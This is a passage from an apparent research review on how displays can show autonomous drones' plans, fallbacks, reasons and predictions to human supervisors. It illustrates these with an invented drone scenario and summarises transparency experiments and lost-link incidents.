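Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008) describe a later adaptation of the event timeline for a commander who supervises a team of drone operators. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (2014), evaluated an interactive version on a screen beside the main displays. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, people recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with it. This is better evidence for event timelines than the study with nine students. However, the commander supervised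 human operators, who can answer questions about what happened.

Remote ship operators may have more to catch up on, because a ship can sail for hours without needing help. Thomas Porathe, who studies ship navigation, has proposed a display to help such an operator understand the situation quickly. An operator called to an unfamiliar ship has no earlier knowledge of its situation to update, so a list of recent changes would not be enough. The operator would first need to know the ship's current plan, then what had gone wrong and how much time was left. The supervisor who took over the drones at 13:00 was in a similar position.

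### Flagging surprising actions

Another way to save the supervisor's attention is to point out only the actions the supervisor probably doesn't expect. *Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020), a patent application from the research institute SRI International, describes software that does this. Myers and Gervasio accept that a simple display of current plans helps somewhat, but argue that in complex settings it may not explain why the machine made a strange choice.

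The software keeps a record of the machine's tasks, the plans it considered and its reasons for choosing among them. One or more classifiers, which may be hand-written rules or trained models, then use each action, its context and the reason for it to estimate how likely the action is to surprise the user. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the software displays an explanation without waiting for a question. It can do this before the machine acts, so the user has a chance to change the action.

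The application describes several kinds of surprise, each of which could arise with drone B:

| Source of surprise | What drone B might do |
|---|---|
| A change from past behaviour | Approach the bridge from the west after using the east bank all week |
| A broken preference | Fly over houses because it would otherwise miss its deadline |
| A rare event | Land during a sudden hailstorm |
| Something the person doesn't know | Avoid a cable that only its camera has detected |
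| A choice between equally good options | Pick one of two identical landing spots |
| A departure from the plan | Leave sector 2 before finishing the search |
| An indirect route | Fly away from the bridge to get round a hill |

The explanation depends on the type of surprise. If B had broken a preference, the message would say so and give the reason. If B had chosen between two identical landing spots, the message would say that they were equally good, so the supervisor wouldn't look for a reason that didn't exist.

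Myers and Gervasio use general norms of sensible behaviour, such as flying directly towards a destination, rather than trying to model everything a particular person expects. This makes the software simpler, but different things can surprise different supervisors. B's departure for the bridge at 14:06 would seem routine to somebody who attended the morning briefing but would puzzle the colleague who took over at 13:00.

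False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose the three drones take 180 actions an hour, of which 9 would surprise the supervisor. If the software catches 8 of these but also flags 10% of the other 171, it produces about 25 messages an hour, and only about a third of them are useful. A higher threshold would produce fewer messages but miss more surprises. As with a layered display, the supervisor might also take silence to mean that all was well.

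*Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018), a paper from SRI, argues that timely, brief explanations can stop people losing trust in a machine that only appears to be misbehaving. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a study of robot failures, gives this some support. People rated explanations as more timely and understandable when the robot's system offered them proactively rather than reactively. They also trusted the proactive system more, though higher trust is useful only if the robot is trustworthy.

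*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026), however, found no clear benefit from explaining an agent's behaviour, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. It also found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers, which explain why an agent did one thing instead of another. A message for B's supervisor might therefore be "West of the hill, not east: helicopter", with the details available on request.

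These messages work best when added to a plan display. A supervisor who received only the message about the hill would know why B had turned, but might not know that it was still going to the bridge.

### Drone B at 14:10

A combined display for drone B could have a map, a timeline and a few lines of text. In this invented example, B has 46% charge and a good radio link at 14:10. It left sector 2 on time at 14:06, with one strip still unsearched. A rescue helicopter has just entered the valley, and B's planner has moved the route to the west side of the hill.

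The screen shows one line of text each for drones A and C until the supervisor asks for more. B's line has a coloured mark because its route has changed. The line reads, "Bridge, east bank, 14:20 to 14:32, then home. Now passing west of hill: helicopter." The supervisor can open it to see the full display.

| | On the map | On the timeline | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Footsteps from sector 2 to B, with the unsearched strip outlined | Grey bar up to 14:10, with a bookmark at the route change | "Sector 2 searched except last strip" |
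| Committed | Solid line past the hill and through the cutting to the east bank, then home | Solid bars for the inspection and the flight home | "Inspect until pictures complete, charge at 30%, link lost for 60 s, or cancelled" |
| Conditional | Thin dotted lines to home and to the school field | A small flag for each rule that is armed | "30% charge: fly home. No link for 60 s: land on school field" |
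| Unknown | Shading around the helicopter's last position | Pale band from 14:29 to 14:41, when charge may reach 30% | "Bridge last seen standing 13:52. Helicopter's next move unknown" |

A vertical line on the timeline at 14:17 marks the last moment the supervisor can stop B before it enters the cutting. Clicking the bookmark shows the old route and the reason for the change. The inspection also has a bookmark, at 09:30, so the supervisor who missed the briefing can find out who ordered the inspection.

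The pale band is useful even though nothing has gone wrong. It overlaps the last three minutes of the inspection, so B may have to leave before finishing. The supervisor can tell B to photograph the most important part of the bridge first. With only a battery gauge and a 14:20 appointment, the supervisor would have had to work out that B might need to leave early.

The display is crowded, and only an experiment could show whether a supervisor would read it correctly under pressure. If the radio link fails, the solid line shows only B's plan at last contact. The screen should then fade the line, show the age of the data and, after 60 seconds, emphasize the dotted line to the school field.

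Conditional and unknown items need different marks because B has a rule for the conditional ones. Filling in the table can reveal that a rule is missing. If the link failed at 14:16:30, B would have to head for the school field at 14:17:30, when it would be inside the cutting and unable to turn round. Neither standing rule covers this case. Until an engineer decides what B should do there, the map should mark that stretch "response to lost link unknown" instead of showing a dotted line that B can't follow.

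## Alternate plans and how to display them

At 14:10 drone B is committed to inspecting the bridge from the east bank, but its software also holds three plans that the drone isn't carrying out. The unchosen option is to inspect from the west bank. The contingency branch is to photograph the piers instead if the drone finds the bridge deck under water. The fallback is to land on the school field if it has no radio link for 60 seconds.

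| Alternate plan | What would put it into effect | What the supervisor can do about it at 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchosen option: west bank | A new decision by B's planner or the supervisor | Order it |
| Contingency branch: piers | What B finds at the bridge | Prepare for either result |
| Fallback: school field | A failure at almost any point in the flight | Check it, and change it while the link works |

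A contingency branch applies at one step of the plan and usually still serves the goal, while a fallback can start almost anywhere and usually abandons the goal. If a map showed the west bank and the school field with the same dotted line, the supervisor might expect B to switch banks without an order, or think B needed an order to land.

### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree shows every way a belief-desire-intention program can achieve a task. The task's goal is at the top, with the plans that could achieve it underneath. Each plan consists of actions and smaller goals, and each smaller goal has plans of its own. The program needs only one plan for each goal, but it has to complete every step of the plan it picks.

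Suppose B can get its pictures by a close inspection or a high pass. A close inspection includes two smaller goals, reaching a bank (east or west) and photographing the structure (hovering at fixed points or flying along it). A high pass requires only a choice among three heights. The number of ways, N, follows from two rules:

N(goal) = sum of N over its plans

N(plan) = product of N over its smaller goals

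A plan containing only actions counts as one way. B therefore has 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 ways to photograph the bridge. The number grows quickly with the depth of the tree. If every goal has two plans and every plan above the bottom layer has two smaller goals, one layer of goals gives 2 ways, two layers give 8, and three give 128.

B's current intention uses one of the seven plans in the tree, and the other six are unchosen options. Some programs try another plan when the first one fails. If B's program does this, trouble on the east bank would send B to the west bank without a new order, so the west bank would also be a contingency branch. The tree alone doesn't show which kind of program B has.

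A screen could summarize the tree instead of drawing it. Yao, de Silva and Logan summarize a hierarchy of goals and plans using the conditions on its basic actions, and distinguish necessary conditions from contingent ones. For B, a working camera is necessary because all seven ways use it, while a clear east bank is contingent because only two need it. A supervisor who read "needs camera; may need east bank clear" would know that a broken camera ends the inspection but a closed east bank doesn't.

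### Choosing which plans to show

The vehicle makes the choices in a goal-plan tree, but in a branched plan some choices depend on what the vehicle finds. A plan with k independent yes-or-no contingencies can unfold in up to 2ᵏ ways, so ten contingencies give up to 1,024. A supervisor who spent five seconds on each of the 1,024 ways would need about 85 minutes.

The true number may be much smaller. If a "yes" at any of ten checks sends B straight home, only 11 outcomes are possible, because B either turns back at one of the checks or finishes the job. A plan like that fits on a screen in full. When a plan doesn't fit, the designer has to choose a few alternates to represent the rest.

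One method for routes on a map is to show the best route in each topological class. This is the idea behind Shaikh and Goodrich's homotopy trigger, which prompts the operator when a new path passes an obstacle on the other side. A route round the far side of a hill may add much more to the supervisor's choices than one that runs 20 metres further west over open ground.

Software can detect the difference by measuring the total angle that a line from the top of the hill to the drone turns as the drone flies from due south of the hill to due north. The line turns 180 degrees clockwise if the drone passes to the west, and 180 degrees anticlockwise if it passes to the east. These totals differ by a full turn, so one route can't be bent into the other without crossing the hill. In 2010 Subhrajit Bhattacharya, Maxim Likhachev and Vijay Kumar built a related calculation into a route planner, which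 could then search for the best route in a class it had not yet covered.

This method can also produce too many alternatives. A drone that can pass each of n obstacles on either side has up to 2ⁿ classes of route, even if it never circles an obstacle. The hill separates B's routes into different classes only if B can't fly over it. Two routes in the same class may also differ in ways that matter to the supervisor. For example, one may reach the east bank before the helicopter does, while the other gets there at the same time as the helicopter.

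Porteous and colleagues choose among whole sequences of actions, which they call execution traces. They measure the difference between two traces by edit distance, the number of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one trace into the other. Differences in sensor readings don't count unless they change what the machine does. They use k-medoids clustering to sort the traces into k groups and represent each group by its most central trace.

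The software can also suggest a value for k. For each trace, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The trace's silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the trace fits its own group much better than any other. The software can use the k with the highest average score. Suppose B's flight could unfold in four ways:

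| Trace | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weir, east bank, photograph, home |
| 2 | Weir, west bank, photograph, home |
| 3 | Weir, home |
| 4 | Weir, land on the riverbank |

Traces 1 and 2 differ by one replacement, as do 3 and 4. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives an average score of 0.59, while the best division into three groups scores 0.29. The screen would therefore show one inspection and one flight that ends early. If it showed trace 3, the supervisor would not learn that B might land on the riverbank, where people may be waiting for rescue.

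Edit distance counts harmless and dangerous changes equally, and a central trace is typical by design. The method therefore suits a supervisor who wants a general idea of what could happen, but one looking for the worst case needs a different rule, such as always including any trace that ends in an unplanned landing.

### What people learned from selected traces

Porteous and colleagues tested their method on a task from shipbuilding. A simulated robot had to build walls on ground that might be covered in rubble, and clear any rubble in its way. Their planner starts with an optimistic plan, which assumes convenient sensor readings, and adds a branch wherever a reading could turn out differently.

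The interface draws the whole branched plan as a tree spreading out from the centre of a circle, with coloured lines along the selected traces. It then animates one trace at a time in 3D, showing simulated actions as turquoise wireframes and real ones as solid grey objects so that viewers don't confuse the two. *An Interface for Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making*, by Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, describes a demonstration version in which the user can also choose a branch to explore and rewind it.

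The researchers recruited 24 native English speakers for an online study and randomly assigned them to three groups. All of them watched the robot carry out the same job, in which its sensor readings departed from the optimistic plan four times. One group saw the tree and ten selected traces before the robot started. Another group saw the tree, then two selected traces at the start and two more after each departure. The baseline group saw neither the tree nor selected traces. Every group also saw simulations of the optimistic plan, which the planner updated after each departure.

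| Result | Ten traces at the start | Two traces at each stage | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt informed enough to anticipate the robot (0 to 5) | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in that answer (0 to 5) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Picked the robot's next action correctly | 61.1% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Picked its overall goal correctly at the end | 66.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

People who saw ten traces at the start felt the best informed, but they predicted the next action no better than the baseline group. After the third departure, only one in three of them was right. By then the robot had probably moved away from most of the traces they had watched. The group that saw two traces at a time scored 87.5% at both the third and fourth departures.

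The results favour showing a few alternates when they become relevant, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the staged group and the baseline is 12.5 percentage points, which is one person in a group of eight. Porteous and colleagues report no tests of statistical significance. Their percentages also fit groups of nine, eight and ten, which would make 27 people instead of 24. The participants had nothing to do but watch one slow robot, while a drone supervisor would have to look at the new traces during a flight.

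A mission briefing may leave supervisors more confident in their predictions than their accuracy warrants. A supervisor who has watched ten possible flights in the morning may feel ready for the afternoon but still be unable to say what B will do after an unexpected turn.

### Comparing options

Displays for choosing between plans have to show what each plan would achieve and what its drawbacks would be. Hansen, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *Courses of Action Display for Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Control*, designed such a display for one person in charge of several uncrewed vehicles. "Course of action" is the military term for a plan under consideration.

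US Air Force researchers have drawn such options on a parallel coordinates plot. The plot has a vertical axis for each criterion, such as time, fuel and the risk of detection, and each option is a line that crosses all the axes. When an option is high on one axis and low on the next, the line's slope shows the trade-off. Twelve people at an Air Force base used a plot like this to choose among eight options in 30 seconds. They chose fastest when it showed four options and slowest when it showed only the software's top-ranked option, because then they kept looking up the others.

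In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) describe two displays they built for crews who will direct the US Army's robotic combat vehicles. The existing interface drew a simple line from the vehicle to its destination, which didn't show how the vehicle would get through the streets in between. Their transparent route planner draws the route the vehicle will take.

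The planner divides the map into squares 3 metres across and gives each square a penalty for obstacles, for electronic threats such as jammers, and for physical threats such as roadside bombs. It then finds the route with the lowest total penalty, counting only the types the crew has selected. The crew can produce alternates by changing the selection.

In the evaluation, ten civilian employees of the Army's laboratory looked at a route on one of the two displays and drew where they thought the vehicle would go. The researchers measured the area between the drawn route and the true one. The average error was 6,866 squares with the existing interface and 1,195 with the new planner, about 83% less. The task was easy with the new planner, because people only had to copy a line they could see, and Perelman and colleagues accept that the remaining error reflects the drawing task. Still, the evaluation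 shows that a simple line to the destination can badly mislead people about the route.

The second display, called the comparator, plots each route as a coloured symbol on several scales, such as fuel use, radio signal and distance from possible bombs. Its layout draws on earlier plots, including one from the IMPACT experiments on how people choose between plans. The ten participants had to work out which factors the planner had used to choose a route: obstacles alone, electronic threats, physical threats, or all of them. They did 44 trials with only the map and then the same 44 with the comparator. Nine of the ten improved, and the average gain was 15.9%, below the programme's target of 25%.

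Some of that gain may be practice, because everybody used the comparator second and on routes they had already seen. The participants also saw one route at a time, so the evaluation never tested a comparison. And they found the vertical scale hard to understand. Perelman and colleagues replaced it with one that turns each route's cost, x, into a height:

f(x) = (2 − x / min x) + |min(2 − x / min x)|

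Two routes with costs of 100 and 150 get heights of 1.5 and 1.0. If the crew adds a poor route with a cost of 300, the heights become 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The gap between the first two is still 0.5, but both symbols have moved up, so a crew member who remembers the old heights may think the routes have improved.

Other displays put the current plan beside its possible replacement. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues studied people working with a planner that assigns search, tracking and attack tasks to a network of vehicles. Such planners are faster than people but can fail in unforeseen situations. The system's schedule comparison tool shows the current schedule, the one the planner proposes, and a working copy. Simple shapes show how much of the area each schedule would search and what share of the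 high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it includes.

The supervisor can drag an omitted task into the working copy. The planner then tries to fit it in, and the supervisor can compare the result with the other two schedules before accepting anything. Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, though it didn't significantly help with tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. They measured the person, planner and interface together, so it's unknown how much the comparison tool contributed.

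*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display, designed at the German Aerospace Center, for fighter pilots who will direct several drones while flying. A column for the current plan shows its expected success rate. Bars below the rate show how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how much risk it carries. Icons under the bars cover matters such as timing, resources and danger to the drones. They are grey when all is well and turn yellow or red as problems grow.

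In their example, an anti-aircraft missile system appears beside a runway that eight drones are about to attack. The current plan's icons for tasks and for danger to the drones turn red, and the planner offers plans A and B in two more columns. The pilot can put both on the map, one in blue and one in brown, to see which drone would attack which target. A panel compares the timing of every task. The old plan stays in view throughout, so the pilot can see both its problems and the possible replacements.

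The single success rate is the weakest part of the design. In another example from Ernst and colleagues, a plan that meets 60% of its objectives at 80% risk gets an overall rate of 40%. The paper gives no formula, but the rate may be the average of the 60% and the 20% left after subtracting the risk from 100%. If so, a plan that met only 20% of its objectives at 40% risk would also get 40%. A hurried pilot who read only the overall rate would treat these two very different plans as equal. Ernst and colleagues involved fighter pilots in the design but had not yet evaluated the finished display with them.

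All these displays compare plans that somebody has already thought of, but the supervisor may want to know why an option is missing. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, studied a planner that answers such questions by naming what the person would have to give up. If B's supervisor asked why the plan doesn't include the last strip of sector 2, the answer might be "Because B would miss the 14:20 inspection." People who could get these answers found better trade-offs than people who couldn't. One such line of text may be more useful to a busy supervisor than a third column of figures.

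### Fallbacks for a lost link

A drone's lost-link procedure is a fallback that it must carry out without help. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, can make a drone fly home, retrace its outward path, land where it is or carry on with its mission. The operator chooses one of these before the flight, so two drones of the same model may behave differently when they lose their links.

For drone B, the supervisor needs to know at least the following before the link fails. The details are invented.

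| What to know | Drone B's procedure | A likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| When the count starts | When B stops receiving signals from the ground | Expecting B to divert when only its own transmitter has failed |
| What B does during the count | Continues its current plan for 60 seconds | Looking for B near its last reported position |
| Where it goes | Straight to the school field at a height of 60 metres | Sending drone C across its path |
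| Whether the place is usable | Somebody last checked the field at 09:30 | Letting B land among people who have since gathered there |
| What happens if the link returns | B keeps going to the field until it gets a new order | Expecting it to resume the inspection |

The first row matters because a radio link can fail in only one direction. If B's transmitter fails but its receiver still works, the supervisor's screen freezes, but B flies on to the bridge instead of starting its lost-link procedure. The supervisor, who sees a dead link, may clear the school field for a drone that isn't coming.

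The last row follows ArduPilot, which keeps a drone in its fallback after contact returns until the operator selects another mode. This keeps the drone from switching back and forth when the signal is weak, but the operator has to remember to change the mode.

A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the plan it replaces. In April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone was patrolling near Nogales, Arizona, when its pilot's console locked up. The pilot moved to a second console, where a lever was set to cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why. He switched off the ground transmitter so the drone would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact returned. The drone couldn't climb without an engine,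 and it crashed.

The pilot knew the procedure but had no sign that the aircraft could no longer carry it out. A line reading "lost link: climb to 15,000 feet" would not have helped him, but "lost link: climb unavailable, no engine power" might have. To show this, the software has to keep checking whether the vehicle, in its current state, can still carry out each fallback.

A vehicle may fail to start even a feasible fallback. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as planned, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control. A supervisor should therefore treat the displayed fallback as a prediction and keep checking radar or other pilots' reports for the vehicle. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can send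 the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers to a lost link. The code doesn't show where the drone will go, so controllers need the supervisor to know.

### Plans that wait for approval

A plan that needs a person's approval is hard to classify. Suppose B stops at the weir and asks permission to go on to the east bank. B has planned the flight in detail but isn't committed to it. It is committed only to waiting, and to doing whatever its rules require if nobody answers. A solid line to the east bank would show the supervisor an intention that B doesn't yet have.

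In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, overseen by a person called the technical supervisor. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, section 1e requires it to stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. It must then be able to propose manoeuvres for continuing and give the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve one.

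The technical supervisor must assess the proposal and, under section 1f, may release the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. Under the Act, the supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle must check and refuse if it would endanger people. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop.

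Under the Act, the supervisor's approval thus comes after the fallback. The car has already stopped when the supervisor reads the proposal, so a slow answer causes a delay but shouldn't cause a crash. Drone B would have the same protection at the weir, where it can hover, but not in the cutting. However, a stopped car still obstructs other traffic, and a hovering drone uses up its battery.

The supervisor also needs enough information to disagree. *IMMENS*, by Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, describes a Dutch naval system that proposes plans to a warship's command team, which makes the final decision. When a team member points at a proposed medical evacuation, the screen highlights the helicopter that would carry it out, the helicopter's place on the map and the goal the evacuation serves (the safety of personnel). Missing links are visible too, so the team may notice that the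 software has overlooked a resource the task needs. Barnhoorn and colleagues acknowledge that a highlight shows only that two things are related. A highlighted rule might be the reason for the plan or an obstacle to it.

Driverless-taxi companies describe less formally which decisions the car makes and which a person makes. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

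Approval breaks down quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 420 requests a minute and 500 arrive. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait almost two minutes for an answer that takes a few seconds to give.

By February 2026, when Waymo and six other companies answered Senator Markey, the emphasis was on human supervisors advising the software. The software nearly always controls the steering, but whether it or the supervisor makes the final decision on a manoeuvre depends on which of them suggested it.

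| Who puts the manoeuvre forward | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|
| A driverless car in Germany | The technical supervisor, by not releasing it |
| A technical supervisor in Germany | The car, if it would endanger people |
| A Motional car | Remote staff, by not approving it |
| A Waymo agent | Waymo's software |

Waymo's two accounts are compatible, since the software still drove the cars during the power cut. But when a car waits for a confirmation, a person makes part of the decision, whatever the company calls the answer. This was also true when a Waymo car passed a school bus after an agent answered its question incorrectly.

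A request for approval should therefore show what the vehicle will do after each possible response, including no response. At the weir, B's message could read: "Proposed: east bank by 14:20. If approved, B enters the cutting at once and can't turn back. If refused, B flies home. If nobody answers by 14:19, B flies home." The time limit also prevents a late click from approving a flight that was safe two minutes earlier but may no longer be.

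## How much to show: experiments on plans, reasons and predictions

When drone B waits at the weir for permission to continue, its message can be short or long. "East bank by 14:20" gives the plan. "West bank closed: power line down" gives the reason for the plan. "Pictures complete by 14:32, about 32% charge left" gives the predicted outcome.

Any of these lines can be wrong while the others are right. If a repair crew has cleared the power line, B still plans to use the east bank, but for a reason that no longer applies. If B's battery gauge is faulty, the prediction may be wrong even though the plan and the reason are right. A supervisor who sees all three lines has more chances to catch a mistake, but also more to read.

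### Chen's three levels

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sorted this information into three levels in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Their model draws on Endsley's account of situation awareness, on belief-desire-intention agents, and on a proposal that an interface should show a machine's purpose, process and performance.

| Level | What the interface shows | For drone B at the weir |
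|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Holding at weir. Next: east bank by 14:20" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "West bank closed: power line down" |
| 3 | Its projection of what will happen, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Pictures by 14:32, about 32% charge left. Wind at bridge unknown" |

Chen's levels describe information on a screen, so a designer can leave one out, unlike Endsley's levels of a person's understanding, each of which builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator in a hurry, who may need only the proposed action and its likely result. At the weir, the display could show "East bank. B can't turn back after the weir" and make the reason available later.

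Level 1 includes B's position, its goal of photographing the bridge and its commitment to the east bank, but a supervisor who knew only the position and the goal could not have kept B away from the helicopter in time. Many experiments start with level 1 and add reasons and predictions. Every participant sees the plan, so the results show how much the additions help but not whether showing the intention itself helps.

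Chen and colleagues wanted calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's actual reliability. They did not expect more transparency always to increase trust. If the screen shows that B chose its route from an hour-old photograph, the supervisor should trust the route less.

They did expect workload to rise, because a fuller screen takes longer to read. They thought designers could offset part of this by having the software do calculations the operator would otherwise do.

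### Lyons's broader model

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, had published a broader model in 2013. One half covers what a robot conveys about itself: its purpose, its current task, how it makes decisions and what it detects around it. The other half covers the information the robot has about the human and the team, including who is responsible for each job and whether the person is tired or overloaded.

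This second half deals with misunderstandings that Chen's levels may not cover. B's screen could show a correct plan, reason and prediction while the supervisor wrongly assumed that B's software was watching for helicopters. A line reading "Air traffic: supervisor is watching" would correct the mistake. B's software might also infer from a lack of clicks that the supervisor was busy, and hold back minor messages without the supervisor knowing.

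Researchers have tested this part of the model much less. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), covers 17 experiments published up to January 2021. Eight used Chen's model and only one used Lyons's. That one tested a self-driving car's display that showed what the car perceived, why it made each manoeuvre and when its automatic mode was available. All of this information was about the car rather than the driver.

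### Accepting sound plans and rejecting bad ones

In many of the experiments, software proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. This gives four possible results:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposal | Correct acceptance | Disuse of good advice |
| Bad proposal | Misuse of bad advice | Correct rejection |

The share of right answers is a poor summary of these results. If 80 of 100 proposals are sound, somebody who accepts all of them without reading any will be right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often use two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of sound proposals the person accepts and F the share of bad proposals the person accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve:

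d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling sound proposals from bad ones. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting proposals, whether they are sound or bad.

The two measures can move in ways that matter for safety. In this invented example, a supervisor judges 100 proposals with each of two displays:

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons |
|---|---|---|
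| Sound proposals accepted | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Bad proposals rejected | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right answers in total | 84 | 87 |
| d′ | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.53 |

With the reasons shown, the supervisor gives more right answers and is better at telling the proposals apart, but also accepts seven bad plans instead of six. If accepting a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the total harm rises from 70 units to 76. Correct rejections matter most for a supervisor whose main job is to stop the occasional dangerous plan, and the experiments' results differ most on those.

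### The IMPACT experiments

IMPACT was a US military research project in which one person directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles with help from planning software. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested how much the software should show. The software recommended a main plan and a backup for every mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

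With more transparency, people accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones. Their trust also rose, but their workload and response times did not. Greater trust is generally hard to justify when software is wrong on 37.5% of missions, but here it did not stop people from catching the mistakes.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, a later study by Stowers and colleagues, compared three displays in a base-defence task. The first showed the vehicles and their proposed routes on a map, the second added an explanation of the software's reasoning, and the third also listed the uncertainties in the plans. Performance and trust calibration improved. Because all three displays showed the routes, the study tested the effect of adding reasons and uncertainties.

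People may dislike seeing uncertainty even when they use it well. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) reported that operators found an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, although they performed better and relied more on its key parts. A designer who went by users' preferences might therefore remove the version that worked better. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that trust stopped rising once the interface included uncertainty. That may be appropriate, since a good reason for doubt should limit trust.

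It is less clear whether the extra information slows people down. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues lists one experiment with several unmanned vehicles in which people responded more slowly to proposals, and another that found no clear difference in response time.

### The Recommender experiments

Researchers in Australia have repeatedly used a simpler task, in which a person picks one of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depends on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission weights these factors differently, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Conditions along the route, such as rain, also raise or lower a vehicle's scores. Software called the Recommender suggests one vehicle as plan A, and the participant accepts it or picks plan B.

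With low transparency, the screen shows how the Recommender weighted the three factors. With high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, and bar graphs of how it calculated the scores.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students judged 200 missions each, and the Recommender's advice was wrong on a quarter of them. With high transparency, the students accepted more of the sound advice, decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. They were also better overall at telling sound advice from bad. But they did not reject more of the bad advice, and their general tendency to accept advice was stronger.

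Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments with this task. On average, high transparency led people to accept sound advice more often, decide faster, report less workload and trust the Recommender more. It did not increase correct rejections.

The display may explain why. When the Recommender overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the bar graph, and the vehicle kept its uncorrected score. A green border marked the Recommender's preferred vehicle on each factor, and it could surround the wrong bar. To catch the error, a participant had to notice a missing symbol on a graph that looked complete, then check the graph against the map.

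The same thing could happen at the weir. "West bank closed: power line down" is a true reason for using the east bank, but the supervisor can't tell from it that B's planner has no information about the helicopter. A line listing what B has not checked, such as "No air traffic data since 14:02", would give the supervisor a better chance of noticing the gap.

With high transparency, the graph also added the effect of the rain to the score, which participants with low transparency had to do in their heads. Part of the improvement in speed and workload may therefore have come from having less arithmetic to do rather than from understanding the machine better. This would also explain why workload fell although Chen and colleagues expected a fuller screen to increase it.

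### A less favourable result

An earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), on managing several unmanned vehicles, is harder to reconcile with the others. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants in the 2021 experiment rejected fewer bad proposals when transparency increased, and became worse at telling bad proposals from sound ones. Yet the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues appears to count the same experiment as evidence that transparency makes decisions more accurate.

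Both accounts could be right. When most proposals are sound, people who accept more of them can give more right answers even though their judgment has become worse. Or a moderate amount of information may have helped and a larger amount hurt. Either way, tests of a supervisor's display need to score responses to bad plans separately, because overall accuracy can hide a growing habit of agreeing.

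### Telling the supervisor how sure the machine is

A confidence rating might break that habit. In the 2024 Recommender experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw a label on each mission showing whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these meant 90% and 60%.

The labels brought no overall improvement. When the software was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of both the bad and the sound advice, and took longer to decide. The labels changed how willing students were to accept advice but did not make them better at judging it. High transparency did not make the labels more useful.

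An older study by McGuirl and Sarter found that a confidence display helped pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points to a difference in how often the advice was right. In the icing study, low-confidence advice was right on only 25% of trials, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. Somewhat confident advice from the Recommender was right about 60% of the time, so always rejecting it would have hurt performance.

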